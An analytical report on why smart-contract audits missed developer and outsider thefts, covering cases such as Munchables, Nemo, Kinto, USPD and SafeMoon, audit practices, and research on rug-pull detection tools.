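The developer had prepared the theft before that code was in place. Munchables used an upgradeable contract, and its first logic contract had no verified source. While this earlier version was running, he altered the stored data to record a deposit of 1,000,000 ether in his name. On 21 March the contract moved to the new version with the proper checks, but the upgrade did not change the stored data, so the false deposit remained. Five days later he withdrew against it, and the withdrawal passed the checks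 because the recorded balance was far larger than the amount he took.

Entersoft, a security firm, completed an audit of Munchables in the same month. Rekt does not say whether the audit's scope included the earlier version or the stored balances. The false deposit would have remained even if the running code had matched the audited code exactly. Someone also needed to check what code had previously run at that address and whether the recorded deposits added up to the ether the contract actually held. That sum would have exposed a deposit of a million ether, worth billions of dollars. Adding up the deposits takes more work than comparing bytecode, because a contract's stored data does not include a list of its accounts.

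The rest of the Munchables team also appears to have been deceived. Blockworks reports that after the theft, the team turned out not to own its contracts. ZachXBT, a pseudonymous investigator of cryptocurrency thefts, found that four developers linked to the theft were probably one person. They had recommended one another for the job and shared payment addresses. Some people suggested a North Korean connection, but nobody has officially confirmed it.

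Whether the whole team or one employee was dishonest affected what happened after the theft. Munchables promptly announced the theft and tracked the money, whereas Swaprum's team moved the funds it had stolen. The Munchables developer handed over the keys without conditions within hours of being exposed by ZachXBT, and about $60.5 million went back to wallets controlled by Blast's contributors. The distinction would not have helped an auditor examining the contract before the theft, because a false deposit looks the same whoever entered it.

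### Nemo Protocol: the same gap without a dishonest developer

An audited project can also end up running unaudited code even if nobody on the team is known to have intended a theft. On 7 September 2025, an attacker took about $2.59 million from Nemo Protocol, a financial service on the Sui blockchain. The company's post-mortem, *Nemo Security Incident Cause Process and Fund Tracing Report*, traces the loss to changes one of its developers made eight months earlier.

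In late 2024 Nemo submitted its code to the audit firm MoveBit, which returned a first set of findings. On 5 January 2025 the developer sent back a version with the fixes and some new features, without pointing out the additions. One of these was a price-quoting function that should only have read the contract's records but, because of a coding error, could also change them. The next day MoveBit issued its final report, with a hash identifying the version it had confirmed. The developer deployed a different version, from an account that needed only one signature.

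Nemo had two later chances to find the problem. In April it began requiring a multisignature wallet for upgrades, but the developer transferred control of the existing contract to that wallet without first installing the audited version. The new rule protected users against future unreviewed upgrades, but the unreviewed version already in use kept running. On 11 August another audit firm, Asymptotic, reported a flaw that Nemo later said it could have fixed with the firm's help. The developer later said he had prioritized a different contract.

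The Block's *Nemo Protocol says unaudited code deployment led to $2.6 million exploit* (2025) also attributes the loss to code that a developer deployed without a proper audit. Neither source accuses him of planning the theft. The fullest account, though, comes from a company explaining a loss to its customers, and it puts most of the blame on one unnamed person.

The account is also unclear about what MoveBit saw. Nemo says it sent MoveBit the version containing the new features, but also that the deployed version was not the one MoveBit confirmed. If the faulty function was in the final submission, MoveBit could have found it by comparing that submission with the first one, and should not have needed the developer to point it out. Otherwise, MoveBit could not have found it. In either case, Nemo had eight months to build the version named in the report and compare it with the deployed code.

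Nemo's developer may have just been careless, but a dishonest one could have taken the same steps of adding code during the repair stage, obtaining a final report, and deploying something else. The check that would have caught the mistake would also have caught fraud, regardless of the auditor's opinion of the developer.

### Kinto and USPD: strangers who arrived first

In 2025, outsiders found a way to put their own code into honest projects on the day of deployment. Developers who deploy an upgradeable contract must also initialize it, which includes naming its administrator. Some developers do this in a second transaction, and until it goes through, an outsider can initialize the contract and become its administrator.

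Security researchers already knew of this weakness, and ordinarily the real owners would notice because their own attempt would fail. An unknown attacker made the owners' attempt appear to succeed. The attacker placed a hidden contract between the proxy and the audited logic that passed users' calls along, so everything worked normally. The attacker also made Etherscan display the audited contract as the one in use, and kept administrative control of the projects for weeks or months without the owners knowing.

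Researchers at the security firm Venn noticed the suspicious initializations and contacted Dedaub, another security firm, on 8 July 2025. According to Dedaub's *CPIMP Attack*, the two firms and SEAL 911, an emergency response group, spent 36 hours identifying the affected projects, warning them privately and moving funds to safety. They had to work on many projects almost at once because a visible repair at one might have led the attacker to rob the others. Dedaub reports dozens of infected contracts on networks including Ethereum, Arbitrum and BNB Chain. Protos' *Just another day in DeFi* quotes Venn's figure of "thousands of smart contracts", with more than $10 million at risk. Venn's figure may include contracts that were vulnerable but not yet infected.

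The rescuers missed Kinto, a financial network with a token on Arbitrum. Its team had deployed the token contract on 19 March 2025 at 20:24:40, and the attacker initialized it two seconds later. Venn disclosed its discovery on the evening of 9 July. About twelve hours later, the attacker used the hidden contract to mint 110,000 Kinto tokens and took $1.55 million from trading and lending pools, according to Rekt's *Just Bad Luck?*. Kinto raised about $1 million to continue but announced in September that it was closing.

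Many users assumed that Kinto's team had robbed them, but an outsider is much more likely to have done it. Rekt encouraged the suspicion by pointing to the round number of tokens, a recent unlocking of insiders' holdings and the failure of the founder's previous company, none of which is strong evidence. Venn confirmed that the contract had been vulnerable and that its own researchers had failed to find the flaw in time, as quoted in Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kinto token crashes; community claims rug pull, Kinto claims hack*. The attacker had also used the same method on dozens of unrelated projects, though an insider could have copied it. The founder blamed Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, without public proof.

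He also defended the code, pointing out in The Defiant's *Ethereum L2 Kinto Shuts Down after July Exploit as ‘Fundraising Options Disappeared’* that the proxy came from OpenZeppelin's widely used library and that 30 different auditors had examined it. This is the out-of-scope defence again, this time from the client. The auditors had examined a design that thousands of projects share, but no review of that design could show who had initialized Kinto's copy, which was what mattered in this case.

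An attacker used the same method on USPD, a stablecoin, two months after the public warning. USPD's auditors had been thorough by ordinary standards. Nethermind's *Audit of USPD’s Multi-Stabilizer Protocol* (2025), dated 3 September, describes two weeks of work that included a review of "all privilege boundaries" and led to the repair of three critical flaws. On 16 September the team deployed the proxy at 9:01:59. The attacker initialized it twelve seconds later, and USPD's own initialization followed 24 seconds after that. On 17 September the attacker gave privileges to a second contract, then did nothing visible for eleven weeks. On 4 December the attacker replaced the logic, minted 98 million USPD and took about $1 million, according to Rekt's *USPD*.

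USPD said that the theft "was not a flaw in our smart contract logic". Halborn's *Explained* also says that the attacker used no vulnerability in the audited code. July's rescuers could not have found the infection, as Rekt says they should have, because USPD had not yet deployed its contracts. It is fairer to criticize USPD's team for deploying in two steps after researchers had publicly explained why this was dangerous.

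### Checking what is running

The evidence at USPD was public the whole time. The chain recorded two initializations of the same proxy, 24 seconds apart and from different accounts. The detailed record of any user's transaction would also have shown the proxy passing the call to one contract, which then passed it to another, whereas a normal proxy passes it on only once. An analyst known as ilemi, quoted by Rekt, called the double initialization "a huge red flag" but added that few people know how to search for it. Most people would have looked at Etherscan, which the attacker had set out to fool and which displayed the audited contract. StableMagnet's users had also relied on an explorer, one that did not check libraries.

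Often nobody was responsible for checking beyond the audited files. The auditor 0xmladenov, also quoted by Rekt, said that auditors often leave deployment out of scope, assuming that someone is going to deal with it later, "and too often they're not". OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* likewise explains that an audit does not typically cover how a project configures its connections to other services at deployment.

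Auditors can check deployed contracts when clients ask, so leaving this work out is a matter of custom and price. Nethermind's catalogue of past work lists the scope of its USPD audit as ten core contracts. It also describes a separate "deployment verification" for another client, Mellow, in which Nethermind checked that all 37 deployed contracts matched the audited code and that the team had set proxy ownership and deployment parameters correctly. USPD needed a similar check of proxy ownership, made by reading the chain directly rather than relying on Etherscan. For a third client, Nethermind also examined the on-chain state, the kind of data in which Munchables' false deposit was stored.

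Auditors can sometimes warn about deployment without a separate service. When the audit firm Zellic reviewed a project called cyberRaise, it noticed from the source code that one contract created a proxy without initializing it. In its finding, *The proxy is deployed uninitialized*, Zellic explained that the design was safe only if the proxy was created and initialized in a single transaction. A similar warning would have been useful to USPD, but it is unclear from the accounts of the theft whether its auditors received anything that showed the two-step deployment.

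A deployment verification covers only the code running on the day someone does it. It would have exposed StableMagnet's library and Nemo's unaudited version at any time before the thefts. Compounder and Swaprum would probably have passed one a week before their thefts, when the audited code was still running. For projects like these, someone has to repeat the comparison at every upgrade, before the new code takes effect. Rekt suggested automatic alerts for any transaction sent to a timelock. With an alert, Compounder's users would have known that seven new strategies were coming, but a user would still have had to read the code that day and recognize what was missing.

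## Audit practices that exposed hidden intent, and warnings that changed nothing

Reviewers have sometimes found code for robbing users before anyone is known to have used it. At Lycan Finance, users staked tokens for rewards. RugDoc's *Lycan Finance* warned that the developer could take those tokens at any time through an emergency withdrawal function, even after renouncing the contract (giving up the owner's role). The developer said the code had come in by accident when copying another project. The team then redeployed some of its contracts, but RugDoc found other ways to take users' money in the new versions and concluded that the code was "something intentional".

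The withdrawal function proved only that the developer could steal. The evidence of intent came after the warning, when the developer deployed more of the dangerous code. An honest developer would presumably have removed it. Most audits can establish only what an owner is able to do, because the owner's plans are seldom in the code.

### Listing the owner's powers

The most direct practice is to list everything the privileged accounts can do and the harm each power could cause. ConsenSys Diligence's *Growth Defi V1* (2020), an audit of an investment service, describes the consequences of "malicious or incompetent action by the administrators" and then lists their powers. One power let the administrators choose the exchange where the service sold its earnings, and the auditors wrote that administrators could use it to "simply drain those funds". Another, control over the ratio used for lending,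 gave administrators no obvious way to profit but could cause losses if they neglected it. Because the auditors considered malice and incompetence together, they could describe how administrators might steal funds without accusing them of planning to.

In its Socket audit, Consensys wrote a trust model, a statement of what each party must trust the others to do. Users had to trust Socket's team to set up proper routes (code that connects to outside services) and to keep its privileged account safe. Consensys also explained how someone could use the owner's power to add routes to steal refunds. Celer, one of the bridges, sometimes sends refunds to Socket's main contract, and a separate contract records which user should get each refund. Only the main contract can change those records, but it runs any route the owner adds, so a new route could rewrite them and redirect the refunds.

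Consensys also pointed out a defence that did not depend on the team: the owner could disable a route but not alter it, so users could keep to a list of routes they trusted. Readers could hardly ask more of a centralization finding. Even so, Consensys rated it medium, which did not class the owner's power as a security vulnerability, and the team kept that power while considering a timelock.

Zellic's *Memecoin Launcher* states more bluntly that the owner can "drain all liquidity from the contract" and replace its code, and advises the client to document this clearly for users. Auditors now also check for this kind of power routinely. *Solodit Checklist Explained (10)* (Hans, 2025), part of a series on a security checklist, is about administrators' power to drain users' funds.

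Some developers do restrict their own powers after a warning. RugDoc told readers to stay away from a new exchange because the private wallet that owned it controlled a migrator, a function that moves users' deposits to another contract. The project later put the migrator behind a timelock that would give users two days to leave, but RugDoc still rated the project high risk. At another exchange, GemSwap, the team blocked its own access to the migrator. RugDoc welcomed this only in part in *GemSwap* (2021), because the owner had made too many earlier transactions for the reviewers to be certain that nobody had already used the migrator.

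A list also protects users only if it is complete, and CertiK's warning about Merlin apparently left out the allowance.

### Testing specific promises

Auditors can also start from what the developers have promised. In one report, SolidProof set out to verify that the deployer cannot mint new tokens, burn or lock users' funds, or pause the contract. The findings are plain statements that users can follow without understanding severity ratings. SolidProof's *HedgeX Info*, for instance, lists "Contract owner can mint" and states that the owner cannot blacklist addresses or upgrade the contract. The ability to mint does not make HedgeX dishonest, just as it does not make Circle dishonest, but readers can see that the supply is not fixed.

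Reviewers can test promises about safeguards in the same way. The exchange Soul Swap claimed that a six-hour timelock controlled its MasterChef, the usual name for a contract that holds deposits and pays rewards. RugDoc's *Soul Swap* found this "not entirely accurate". At the time, only the timelock could use the migrator to move deposits, but it could grant that right to any other address, which could then move them without waiting. A misleading promise about a power is better evidence of bad faith than the power alone, though developers also misunderstand their own access rules.

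The weakness of this practice is that someone has to think of the right promise. Merlin's allowance would not have broken any of SolidProof's promises, because the fee account could take the deposits without minting, burning, locking or pausing anything. A true promise can also mislead. SolidProof noted in the same report that the owner could authorize any number of other accounts, so some authority would remain even after the owner renounced the contract. Promises about the future, such as Merlin's promise of a multisignature wallet, also need to be checked later.

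### Comparing a copy with its original

Comparing Merlin with Camelot would have highlighted the two lines that Merlin's developers added. But this method finds only changes, and some copied projects inherit dangerous code from the original. RugDoc reviewed a copy of PancakeSwap, a large exchange, and flagged "migrator code intact". A list of differences would have omitted the migrator because it was unchanged. RugDoc found it by knowing which parts of the original to worry about. The developer responded by restricting the owner to four functions, which did not include the migrator.

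Developers can also steal through functions that are harmless in the code they copied. Alpha Finance was a copy of the exchange Trader Joe. RugDoc's *Alpha Finance* warned that its MasterChef had no timelock. The developers later added a hidden pool, presumably holding their own deposits, multiplied its share of the rewards by ten million and raised the payout to 100 a second. Such contracts are normally able to add pools and set rewards, so even an exact copy of Trader Joe's code would have offered no protection. A timelock would at least have made the new pool public before it paid anything.

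### Checking what is running, and what changes

SolidProof prints a hash of each file it reviews and tells readers that a file with a different hash has changed since the audit. Some RugDoc reviews give the address of a deployed contract. The explanation of ratings in RugDoc's *Foggy Finance* acknowledges that developers might swap in a malicious contract at the last minute, and says that a favourable rating helps only people who are sure they are using "the contract we review".

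RugDoc's *CyberOpera Finance* reports that the project's developers made such a swap, replacing the original contract with one containing theft code and taking about $490. Another $3,300 or so was stuck in the original, which had its own function for locking deposits. RugDoc described the new contract only after the theft.

Comparing deployed code with audited code would in principle catch every deception like StableMagnet's, but it is hard to find a public case in which it exposed a planned theft in time. When Nethermind made this comparison for Mellow, everything matched. Public cases may be scarce partly because developers who expect the comparison have no reason to attempt a swap.

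Watching transactions has a better record. Venn's discovery of the hidden proxies in July 2025 is the clearest case of reviewers finding concealed code before most of the planned thefts. One Venn researcher flagged a problem and a colleague investigated. Dedaub then searched its database for other infected contracts, refining the search over the next few hours until it produced very few false alarms. The infected contracts belonged to well-known projects, including EtherFi, Pendle and Origin. Pendle had migrated away from its infected contracts three weeks earlier, but still lost small amounts because the hidden code made it harder to recover funds.

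Here the code itself was good evidence of intent. A mint function has honest uses, but it is very hard to imagine an honest use for a contract written to reinstall itself after every transaction, deceive Etherscan and resist attempts to rescue the money. But these proxies came from an outsider, who had to hide to keep control. A dishonest owner often doesn't need to hide, because users have already accepted that the owner holds dangerous powers.

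Monitoring also has to leave users enough time to act. Compounder's users had a day, but apparently nobody read the new contracts. On the morning of the Swaprum theft, an investor called Damicale Shilling wrote that the project was "very dangerous", according to DL News' *DeFi protocol in $3m scam was ‘Certik audited’*. He had been looking at blockchain activity connected with its marketing, rather than at the contract. The developers were taking the money by that evening.

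### Checking who the developers are

Because code reveals so little about intention, some audit firms also investigate the developers. The industry calls this KYC ("know your customer"), a term borrowed from banking. Paladin Blockchain Security refused to audit Swaprum because its developers would not disclose their identities. A Paladin representative recalled them objecting that KYC was "only for sus clients". Paladin judged the client well, but Swaprum had an audit from CertiK to show its users, and DL News reported Paladin's refusal only on the day after the theft.

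Lymex failed CertiK's identity check and so never received an audit, but it named CertiK as its auditor anyway. Its users lost about $300,000. The check didn't protect them because the public had no reason to know that Lymex had failed it. CertiK advises people to look for a project on CertiK's website before believing such a claim, which takes a minute and would have shown that this one was false.

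HyperVault, an investment service, had a real audit but also made false claims about others. In September 2025 it said that audits by Spearbit, Pashov and Code4rena were pending. According to Rekt News' *Hypervault*, a user called HypingBull asked Pashov about this and got the reply "First time I hear the project with this name". Code4rena's website listed no HyperVault audit. HypingBull withdrew his money and published a warning on 4 September, when the service held about $700,000.

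Ten days later HyperVault announced that Zenith, a real firm, was starting an audit. Another project, Hybra Finance, saw Zenith's name and promoted HyperVault to its own users. On 24 September Zenith privately delivered a draft report listing 42 vulnerabilities, six rated high, and said the code would need a complete new audit after the fixes. Depositors knew only that an audit had begun. Within two days the team used its privileged access to empty the vaults and vanished with $4.64 million.

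Video calls with HyperVault's supposed founder had also reassured several depositors. Professional checks can fail too. In May 2022, CertiK investigated the core team of a token called Zoro Inu and gave it an identity badge. In June, CertiK found evidence of a rug pull. It passed the team's identities to the FBI. The check may have helped the police, but it did not predict or deter the theft. A check may also cover only part of a team. CertiK says two members of Merlin's team took part in an identity check, in addition to the two who refused.

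Some developers hire stand-ins to take identity checks for them. CertiK's *Unveiling the KYC Actor Industry* draws on an interview with a man who had done this work for more than three years, usually for $20 to $30 a check. Other stand-ins earned as little as $8, and some who played a chief executive earned up to $500 a week. CertiK counted more than 40 websites selling identity badges for cryptocurrency projects, with over 2,000 badges issued, and called most of these services worthless. CertiK sells a competing badge, so it had a motive to criticize them, but the prices it reports for stand-ins make a cheap badge hard to take seriously.

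### SafeMoon: a warning four years before the verdict

SafeMoon, a token launched in March 2021, charged 10% on every transfer. Half of the charge was supposed to go into a trading pool, to make the token easier to buy and sell. SafeMoon's contract sent the LP tokens, the receipts for that money, to its owner. CertiK audited the contract that spring and reported this as its only major finding. CertiK warned that the owner would gradually accumulate a large part of the pool, and recommended a multisignature wallet, a voting system, or some other limit on the owner's control.

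According to InvestorPlace's *SafeMoon Audit*, SafeMoon refused to give up control, answering that its founders' legal liability made a rug pull less likely and that control let it make "continued strategic plays". It then announced the finished audit with a 19-second video containing the words "CERTIK APPROVED", although CertiK's report said that it was not an endorsement. The token's price was up 26% when InvestorPlace published its story.

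CertiK's page for SafeMoon now lists 11 findings, nine of them acknowledged and two partly resolved. (InvestorPlace counted 13; the difference is two informational items.) ForkLog reported that a second firm, HashEx, repeated the warning later in 2021, when the owner's address held LP tokens worth $20 million. The repair would have been a small change, sending the LP tokens to the contract instead of the owner. A developer adapting SafeMoon's code for another token describes this change in *Modifications on Safemoon contract, MultiSig and Time lock*, a thread on OpenZeppelin's forum, and cites CertiK's audit as the reason.

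In May 2025 a US jury convicted SafeMoon's chief executive, Braden John Karony, of conspiracy to commit securities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. He was sentenced to 100 months in prison in February 2026. According to the IRS's *CEO of digital asset company SafeMoon sentenced to 100 months in prison* (2026), he and his co-conspirators told investors the pool was "locked", kept access to it, and diverted millions of dollars for themselves. The announcement does not mention the audit, but CertiK had described this kind of access. By then SafeMoon had attracted millions of holders and reached a peak market value above $8 billion.

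CertiK had found that SafeMoon's owner controlled the LP tokens, but it took a criminal trial to prove the intent to misuse them. According to Protos' *SafeMoon CEO Braden John Karony found guilty on all counts*, Thomas Smith, a co-conspirator who had pleaded guilty, testified that SafeMoon's leaders were willing to use the pool's money for things that "were not emergencies". Investigators also traced the money through private wallets and exchange accounts under false names. The auditors had no such evidence in 2021, and much of it did not yet exist, but they could still recommend taking the LP tokens out of the owner's hands.

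### Why correct warnings protected so few people

SafeMoon's developers commissioned the audit, received its advice, decided whether to follow it and advertised the result. This is the normal arrangement. Consensys writes its reports solely for its clients and says that it owes no duty to anyone else, and that a report is not "an endorsement or indictment of any particular project or team". SolidProof has a similar disclaimer. The people whose money is at risk are therefore reading a report that was written for someone else and expressly avoids what they most need to know, which is whether the project and its team can be trusted.

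*I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (2024), a study of people who had lost money to scams and hacks, cites interviews by Feng and colleagues in which users had difficulty interpreting technical audit reports. Its own results suggest that experience does not solve the problem, since many victims did not change their security habits.

A score or badge is much easier to understand. CertiK gave Merlin a security score of 90, which promoters cited as a sign that the exchange was safe. DL News reports that CertiK cut the score to 38 after the theft. Swaprum announced its CertiK audit as a milestone. Dyma Budorin, the head of Hacken, a competing security firm, said that the centralization finding had not affected Swaprum's score. If he is right, users who looked only at the score got no warning.

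Severity scales can have the same effect. CertiK's *What is Centralization Risk?* advises users not to invest in any project with an unresolved critical issue, but it classifies centralization as major, one grade lower. So the advice did not apply to a project just because its owner could take everyone's money.

One reason for this caution is that centralization was the most common major issue CertiK found in 1,333 audits in 2021. (SC Media's *Centralization, ironically, most common cause of decentralized finance hacks* puts the number at 1,737.) SC Media notes that some projects centralize for good reasons and others out of carelessness. If CertiK had told users to avoid every centralized project, it would have condemned many honest clients, and people might soon have ignored the advice. As at Merlin, a more specific finding would help more than a harsher grade.

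### What auditors say they can do

CertiK responded to critics after Merlin by arguing that audits are meant to find vulnerabilities, not rug pulls, according to CoinMarketCap. It told The Block that audits can identify risks but "cannot prevent malicious activities on the part of rogue developers". In its article on centralization, CertiK adds that an audit is not enough by itself because developers must make the recommended changes, and they often leave even critical issues unfixed. CertiK's Hugh Brooks urged users to read the reports.

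Much of this is true. An auditor cannot force a client to change its code or stop it from launching. If firms refused to audit any project that kept a dangerous power, the developers could go elsewhere or, like Lymex, pretend. Secrecy during an audit also has a purpose, because strangers can exploit a flaw that is published before it is repaired. That argument is weaker for a power that only the owner can use. Disclosing it gives outsiders little to exploit unless they can steal the owner's key, and it warns the people the owner could rob.

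Auditors control what they write, how they score it, whether they record a promised fix as a completed one, and which clients they accept. They can also say publicly which projects they have not audited. CertiK seems to have accepted part of this. After Merlin it promised clearer audit summaries, and a few months later it announced a more prominent display of centralization risks in *Skynet Puts Centralization Risks Front and Center*. Neither change requires the client's cooperation or a judgement about the client's honesty.

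### The practices compared

Most of the catches below exposed a dangerous power or a misleading claim. Only the Lycan review and the hidden proxies also gave strong evidence of intent to steal.

| Practice | What it can detect | Documented catch | Documented failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing privileged powers | What an owner could do, whether or not the owner plans to | Lycan Finance: theft code found, then found again in new contracts | SafeMoon: correct finding, no repair |
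| Testing named promises | A false statement about the code or its safeguards | Soul Swap: a way around the promised timelock | Merlin: promised multisignature wallet recorded as a repair |
| Comparing a copy with its original | Added or altered code | PancakeSwap copy: known dangerous function recognized | Alpha Finance: theft through ordinary functions |
| Matching deployed code to audited code | Substituted or unaudited code | None found before a theft; Mellow's contracts all matched | StableMagnet: nobody compared the library |
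| Checking identities | Developers who won't be accountable | Swaprum: refused by Paladin | Zoro Inu: passed, then robbed users within about a month |
| Watching changes after launch | New code, new administrators, changed settings | Hidden proxies in 2025: found before most of the planned thefts | Compounder: a day's public notice, unused |

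## Surveys of incidents and tests of detection tools

Case reports can show how harmful code got past auditors, but not how often this happens. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms with 218 thefts between January 2022 and late March 2026. The thefts totaled about $7.76 billion. In 105 of them (48%), the victim had already had at least one public audit, and these thefts accounted for about $4.3 billion of the losses.

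### What the Audit Gap study counted

Beyer began with 242 entries from Rekt's archive, kept those with a believable figure for the money stolen, and left out editorials and rug pulls. His rules therefore exclude thefts like those at Merlin and Swaprum. He did not sort the remaining 218 thefts into inside and outside jobs. His categories describe the method, such as private-key compromise (45 thefts) or phishing (12), so a theft by an employee who misused a key would presumably be in the same category as one by a stranger who stole it.

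"Audited" is used loosely here too, to mean that some part of the project had been audited, though not necessarily the part that failed. The largest victim was the exchange Bybit, which lost about $1.4 billion in February 2025 after attackers tricked its staff into approving a disguised upgrade to a wallet contract. Auditors had examined the contract, but not the interface through which the staff approved transactions. Bybit accounts for a third of the losses at audited projects, and excluding it would lower those projects' share of all losses from 55% to about 45%.

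Beyer argues that most of these losses lay beyond what a code audit covers. Of the twelve largest thefts from audited projects, he puts nine outside the usual scope, with causes such as stolen keys and phishing. His own list supports only eight. The ninth is FEI/Rari, which lost $80 million to reentrancy, a bug that lets an outsider call a contract again before it has updated its records. Auditors have looked for reentrancy for years, and it accounts for 2.1% of the findings in Beyer's data. For the three thefts that he does attribute to contract code, he explains that the faulty version came after the audit, lay outside its scope, or contained a path "not fully enumerated during review". That last phrase is a gentle way of describing a bug that the auditors missed. (Beyer works for Oak Security, an audit firm.)

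His broader comparison is more convincing. Stolen keys, phishing, compromised suppliers and manipulated votes together caused 49.6% of the losses but hardly appear in audit findings. Access control, the rules about who may call which function, is the only category in the top four for both findings (9.8%) and losses (12.8%). It is also the category closest to the thefts by developers described so far, since it covers privileged functions whether an owner or an intruder calls them.

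### Why 48% is not a failure rate

The 48% figure is the share of victims that had an audit. Beyer had no count of the audited projects that came to no harm, so the failure rate, meaning the share of audited projects that became victims, cannot be calculated from Beyer's data. If there were 1,000 audited projects, 105 thefts would mean that about one in ten lost money, and if there were 10,000, about one in a hundred.

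The same gap prevents any comparison with unaudited projects, which suffered the other 113 thefts. If 80% of comparable projects had an audit, the theft rate for audited projects would be less than a quarter of the rate for unaudited ones, and audits would look very effective. If only 20% had an audit, the rate would be almost four times as high for audited projects as for unaudited ones. The 48% figure is consistent with either assumption. Even with the right counts, the comparison would be hard to interpret, because projects that hold a lot of money are more likely both to buy audits and to attract thieves.

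The share of victims that had an audit fell from 37 of 53 in 2023 to 17 of 59 in 2025. Audits may have improved, or thieves may have moved on to projects that had never paid for one, and the share alone does not show which. Beyer rightly warns that the 48% does not prove audits useless, but his description of them as "narrowly effective" cannot be supported without the missing count either.

### A third of contracts, or more

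Contracts that give their owners dangerous powers are easier to count than dishonest owners, because software can check hundreds of thousands of contracts. *Definition and Detection of Centralization Defects in Smart Contracts* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines six "centralization defects", drawn from developers' forum posts and audit reports. Each is a way for a contract to depend on one account or one outside source. The paper's tool for detecting these defects flagged 82,446 (33.7%) of 244,424 Ethereum contracts with published source code, a set that excluded duplicates and contracts that almost nobody had used.

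Two of the six defects account for most of that total. In about 30% of contracts, one account could change important settings, such as the fee on a transfer, and in about 30% someone could make such changes without a timelock. The more alarming powers were much rarer. One account could mint tokens at will in 2.4% of contracts, replace the code in 1.4% and destroy the contract in 0.6%.

Lin and colleagues checked samples by hand and estimated that 93.7% of the tool's reports were correct. They also examined 96 contracts that the tool had passed and found a defect in 14 of them. If those samples are typical, the true share of contracts with at least one defect is closer to 40% than to a third.

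Source code does not show whether an owner later handed control to a multisignature wallet or a timelock, so the researchers searched the transaction records for such transfers. For every type of defect, they found them for fewer than 2% of the flagged contracts. Merlin had promised to use a multisignature wallet, which few developers in its position did.

Most of these developers were probably not planning a theft. Lin and colleagues say that an owner may keep such powers to adjust a fee later or manage the supply of a token. They add that safeguards cost money and that developers easily overlook a weakness that does them no harm. The tool was not designed to distinguish these developers from thieves and cannot do so.

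*Exposing Hidden Backdoors in NFT Smart Contracts* (Pathade and Hooli, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from weaker evidence. NFTs are tokens that each stand for a unique item, such as a digital artwork. Pathade and Hooli ran Slither, a widely used program for finding flaws in Solidity code, on 49,940 contracts and gave points for suspicious features. They rated 11,309 (22.6%) high risk and wrote that a substantial minority were "clearly engineered" for central control or rug pulls.

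The study's scoring does not support this claim. Every contract received at least one point, so none could come out clean. The most common warning sign, found in 18,925 contracts, was a withdrawal function that only the owner could call. But someone has to collect the money from selling the artworks, and letting anyone call that function would be far worse. The filter for NFTs also kept about 98,000 of 98,879 contracts, which suggests that it let in many contracts of other kinds. The paper concedes that its score cannot separate malice from carelessness.

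### Rug pulls with nothing in the code

Another way to measure the problem is to count how many known rug pulls relied on malicious code. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RPHunter*, collected 1,048 cases reported before May 2024. They dropped those without source code or any record of trading, which left 645. Three specialists then examined the code and transactions for each.

In 203 cases the contract let its owner restrict who could sell the token, when, or how much. In 189 the owner could tamper with balances, for example by minting in secret, and in 144 the owner could change or redirect a tax. Many contracts had more than one of these features. But 229 of the 645, or 36%, had no obvious malicious code. In most of those, the developers withdrew the valuable assets they had left unlocked in the trading pool.

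In their CRPWarner study, Lin and colleagues found that an even smaller share of rug pulls depended on code. They traced 36 of 93 (39%) to malicious functions, although those 36 caused about half of the losses. In the other 57, developers sold off their own tokens, emptied the pool or abandoned the project. The two teams gathered their cases differently, and RPHunter's team used a broader list of risky code, which may explain much of the gap. On either count, even a perfect reading of the contract would have missed a large share of rug pulls.

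Neither collection shows how common rug pulls are among audited projects. Wu and colleagues applied their tool to 9,528 tokens newly launched on Ethereum in May 2024, and it flagged 4,801, about half. They checked 247 of those by hand and confirmed 90.7%. But 108 of the rug pulls lasted no more than a day, and one ended eight minutes after the token launched. An audit takes weeks, so few of these tokens can have had a serious one.

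### What counts as a correct warning

Tests of detection tools usually report precision, the share of a tool's warnings that are right, and recall, the share of real cases it finds. Both depend heavily on what the testers accept as a real case. For example, two teams tested CRPWarner and got very different results.

The tool applies fixed rules to compiled bytecode. For example, to find a hidden mint function, it looks for a function that only the owner can call and that raises an account's balance without first checking whether the account has enough tokens for a transfer. Its developers tested it on 69 contracts from known rug pulls and reported a precision of 91.8% and a recall of 85.9%. It was best at detecting minting and limits on selling, and worst at detecting functions that take tokens from other people's accounts, missing more than a fifth of them.

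The RPHunter paper then tested CRPWarner on its 645 rug pulls and 1,675 tokens that other researchers had judged benign. Precision fell to 31.2% and recall to 56.2%. The tool flagged 47.3% of the benign tokens.

The lower recall is mostly due to the 229 rug pulls without obvious malicious code, which a tool of this kind has little chance of finding. If all of CRPWarner's correct warnings concerned the other 416 cases, it found about 87% of them, close to its developers' own figure. (The true number is probably lower, since a tool that flags nearly half of all benign tokens will also hit some rug pulls by luck.)

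Precision fell for a different reason. CRPWarner's developers counted a warning as correct if the contract contained the dangerous function, while RPHunter's developers counted it as correct only if the token turned out to be a rug pull. A warning about an honest token whose owner can mint more is therefore correct by the first standard and a false alarm by the second. Auditors face the same difficulty when they write a centralization finding.

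This casts doubt on the estimate by Yanai, Nishida and Unagami, in *An Empirical Study of Backdoor Attacks on Ethereum Smart Contracts*, that 42.2% of 683,153 contracts were backdoors. They counted a contract as a backdoor if either CRPWarner or an older tool, Pied-Piper, flagged it. Since CRPWarner alone flagged 47.3% of the benign tokens in the other test, the tools might have produced a similar figure even if every developer had been honest.

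### RPHunter and TrapHunter

RPHunter uses evidence that the older tools don't. It converts the contract's code into a graph, builds a second graph from the token's first 500 transactions, and trains a neural network on both. On its developers' own data, it reached a precision of 95.3% and a recall of 93.8%. It flagged 1.8% of benign tokens, compared with 12.6% when it used the transactions alone.

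Using only the code, RPHunter still found 89.1% of the rug pulls, even though more than a third of them had no obvious malicious code. Its developers suggest that those contracts differ from honest ones in subtle ways that the network learned to recognize. The network may also have learned to recognize systematic differences between the data sources, since the rug pulls came from security firms' incident lists and the benign tokens from an existing research collection. The hand-checked sample of new tokens is some reassurance, but it measured only false alarms, not missed cases.

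An auditor could not use the full method before launch in any case, because a contract that has not launched has no transactions.

In *TRAPHUNTER*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with RPHunter's, tried using a language model to infer the developer's intention. TrapHunter compares each function in a token with the standard version and uses the model to classify any difference as a suspected trap or an innocent variation. It then replays the suspicious steps on a copy of the blockchain to test whether the trap works. The team tested it with three models, including GPT-5, on 269 malicious contracts containing 501 traps of six types.

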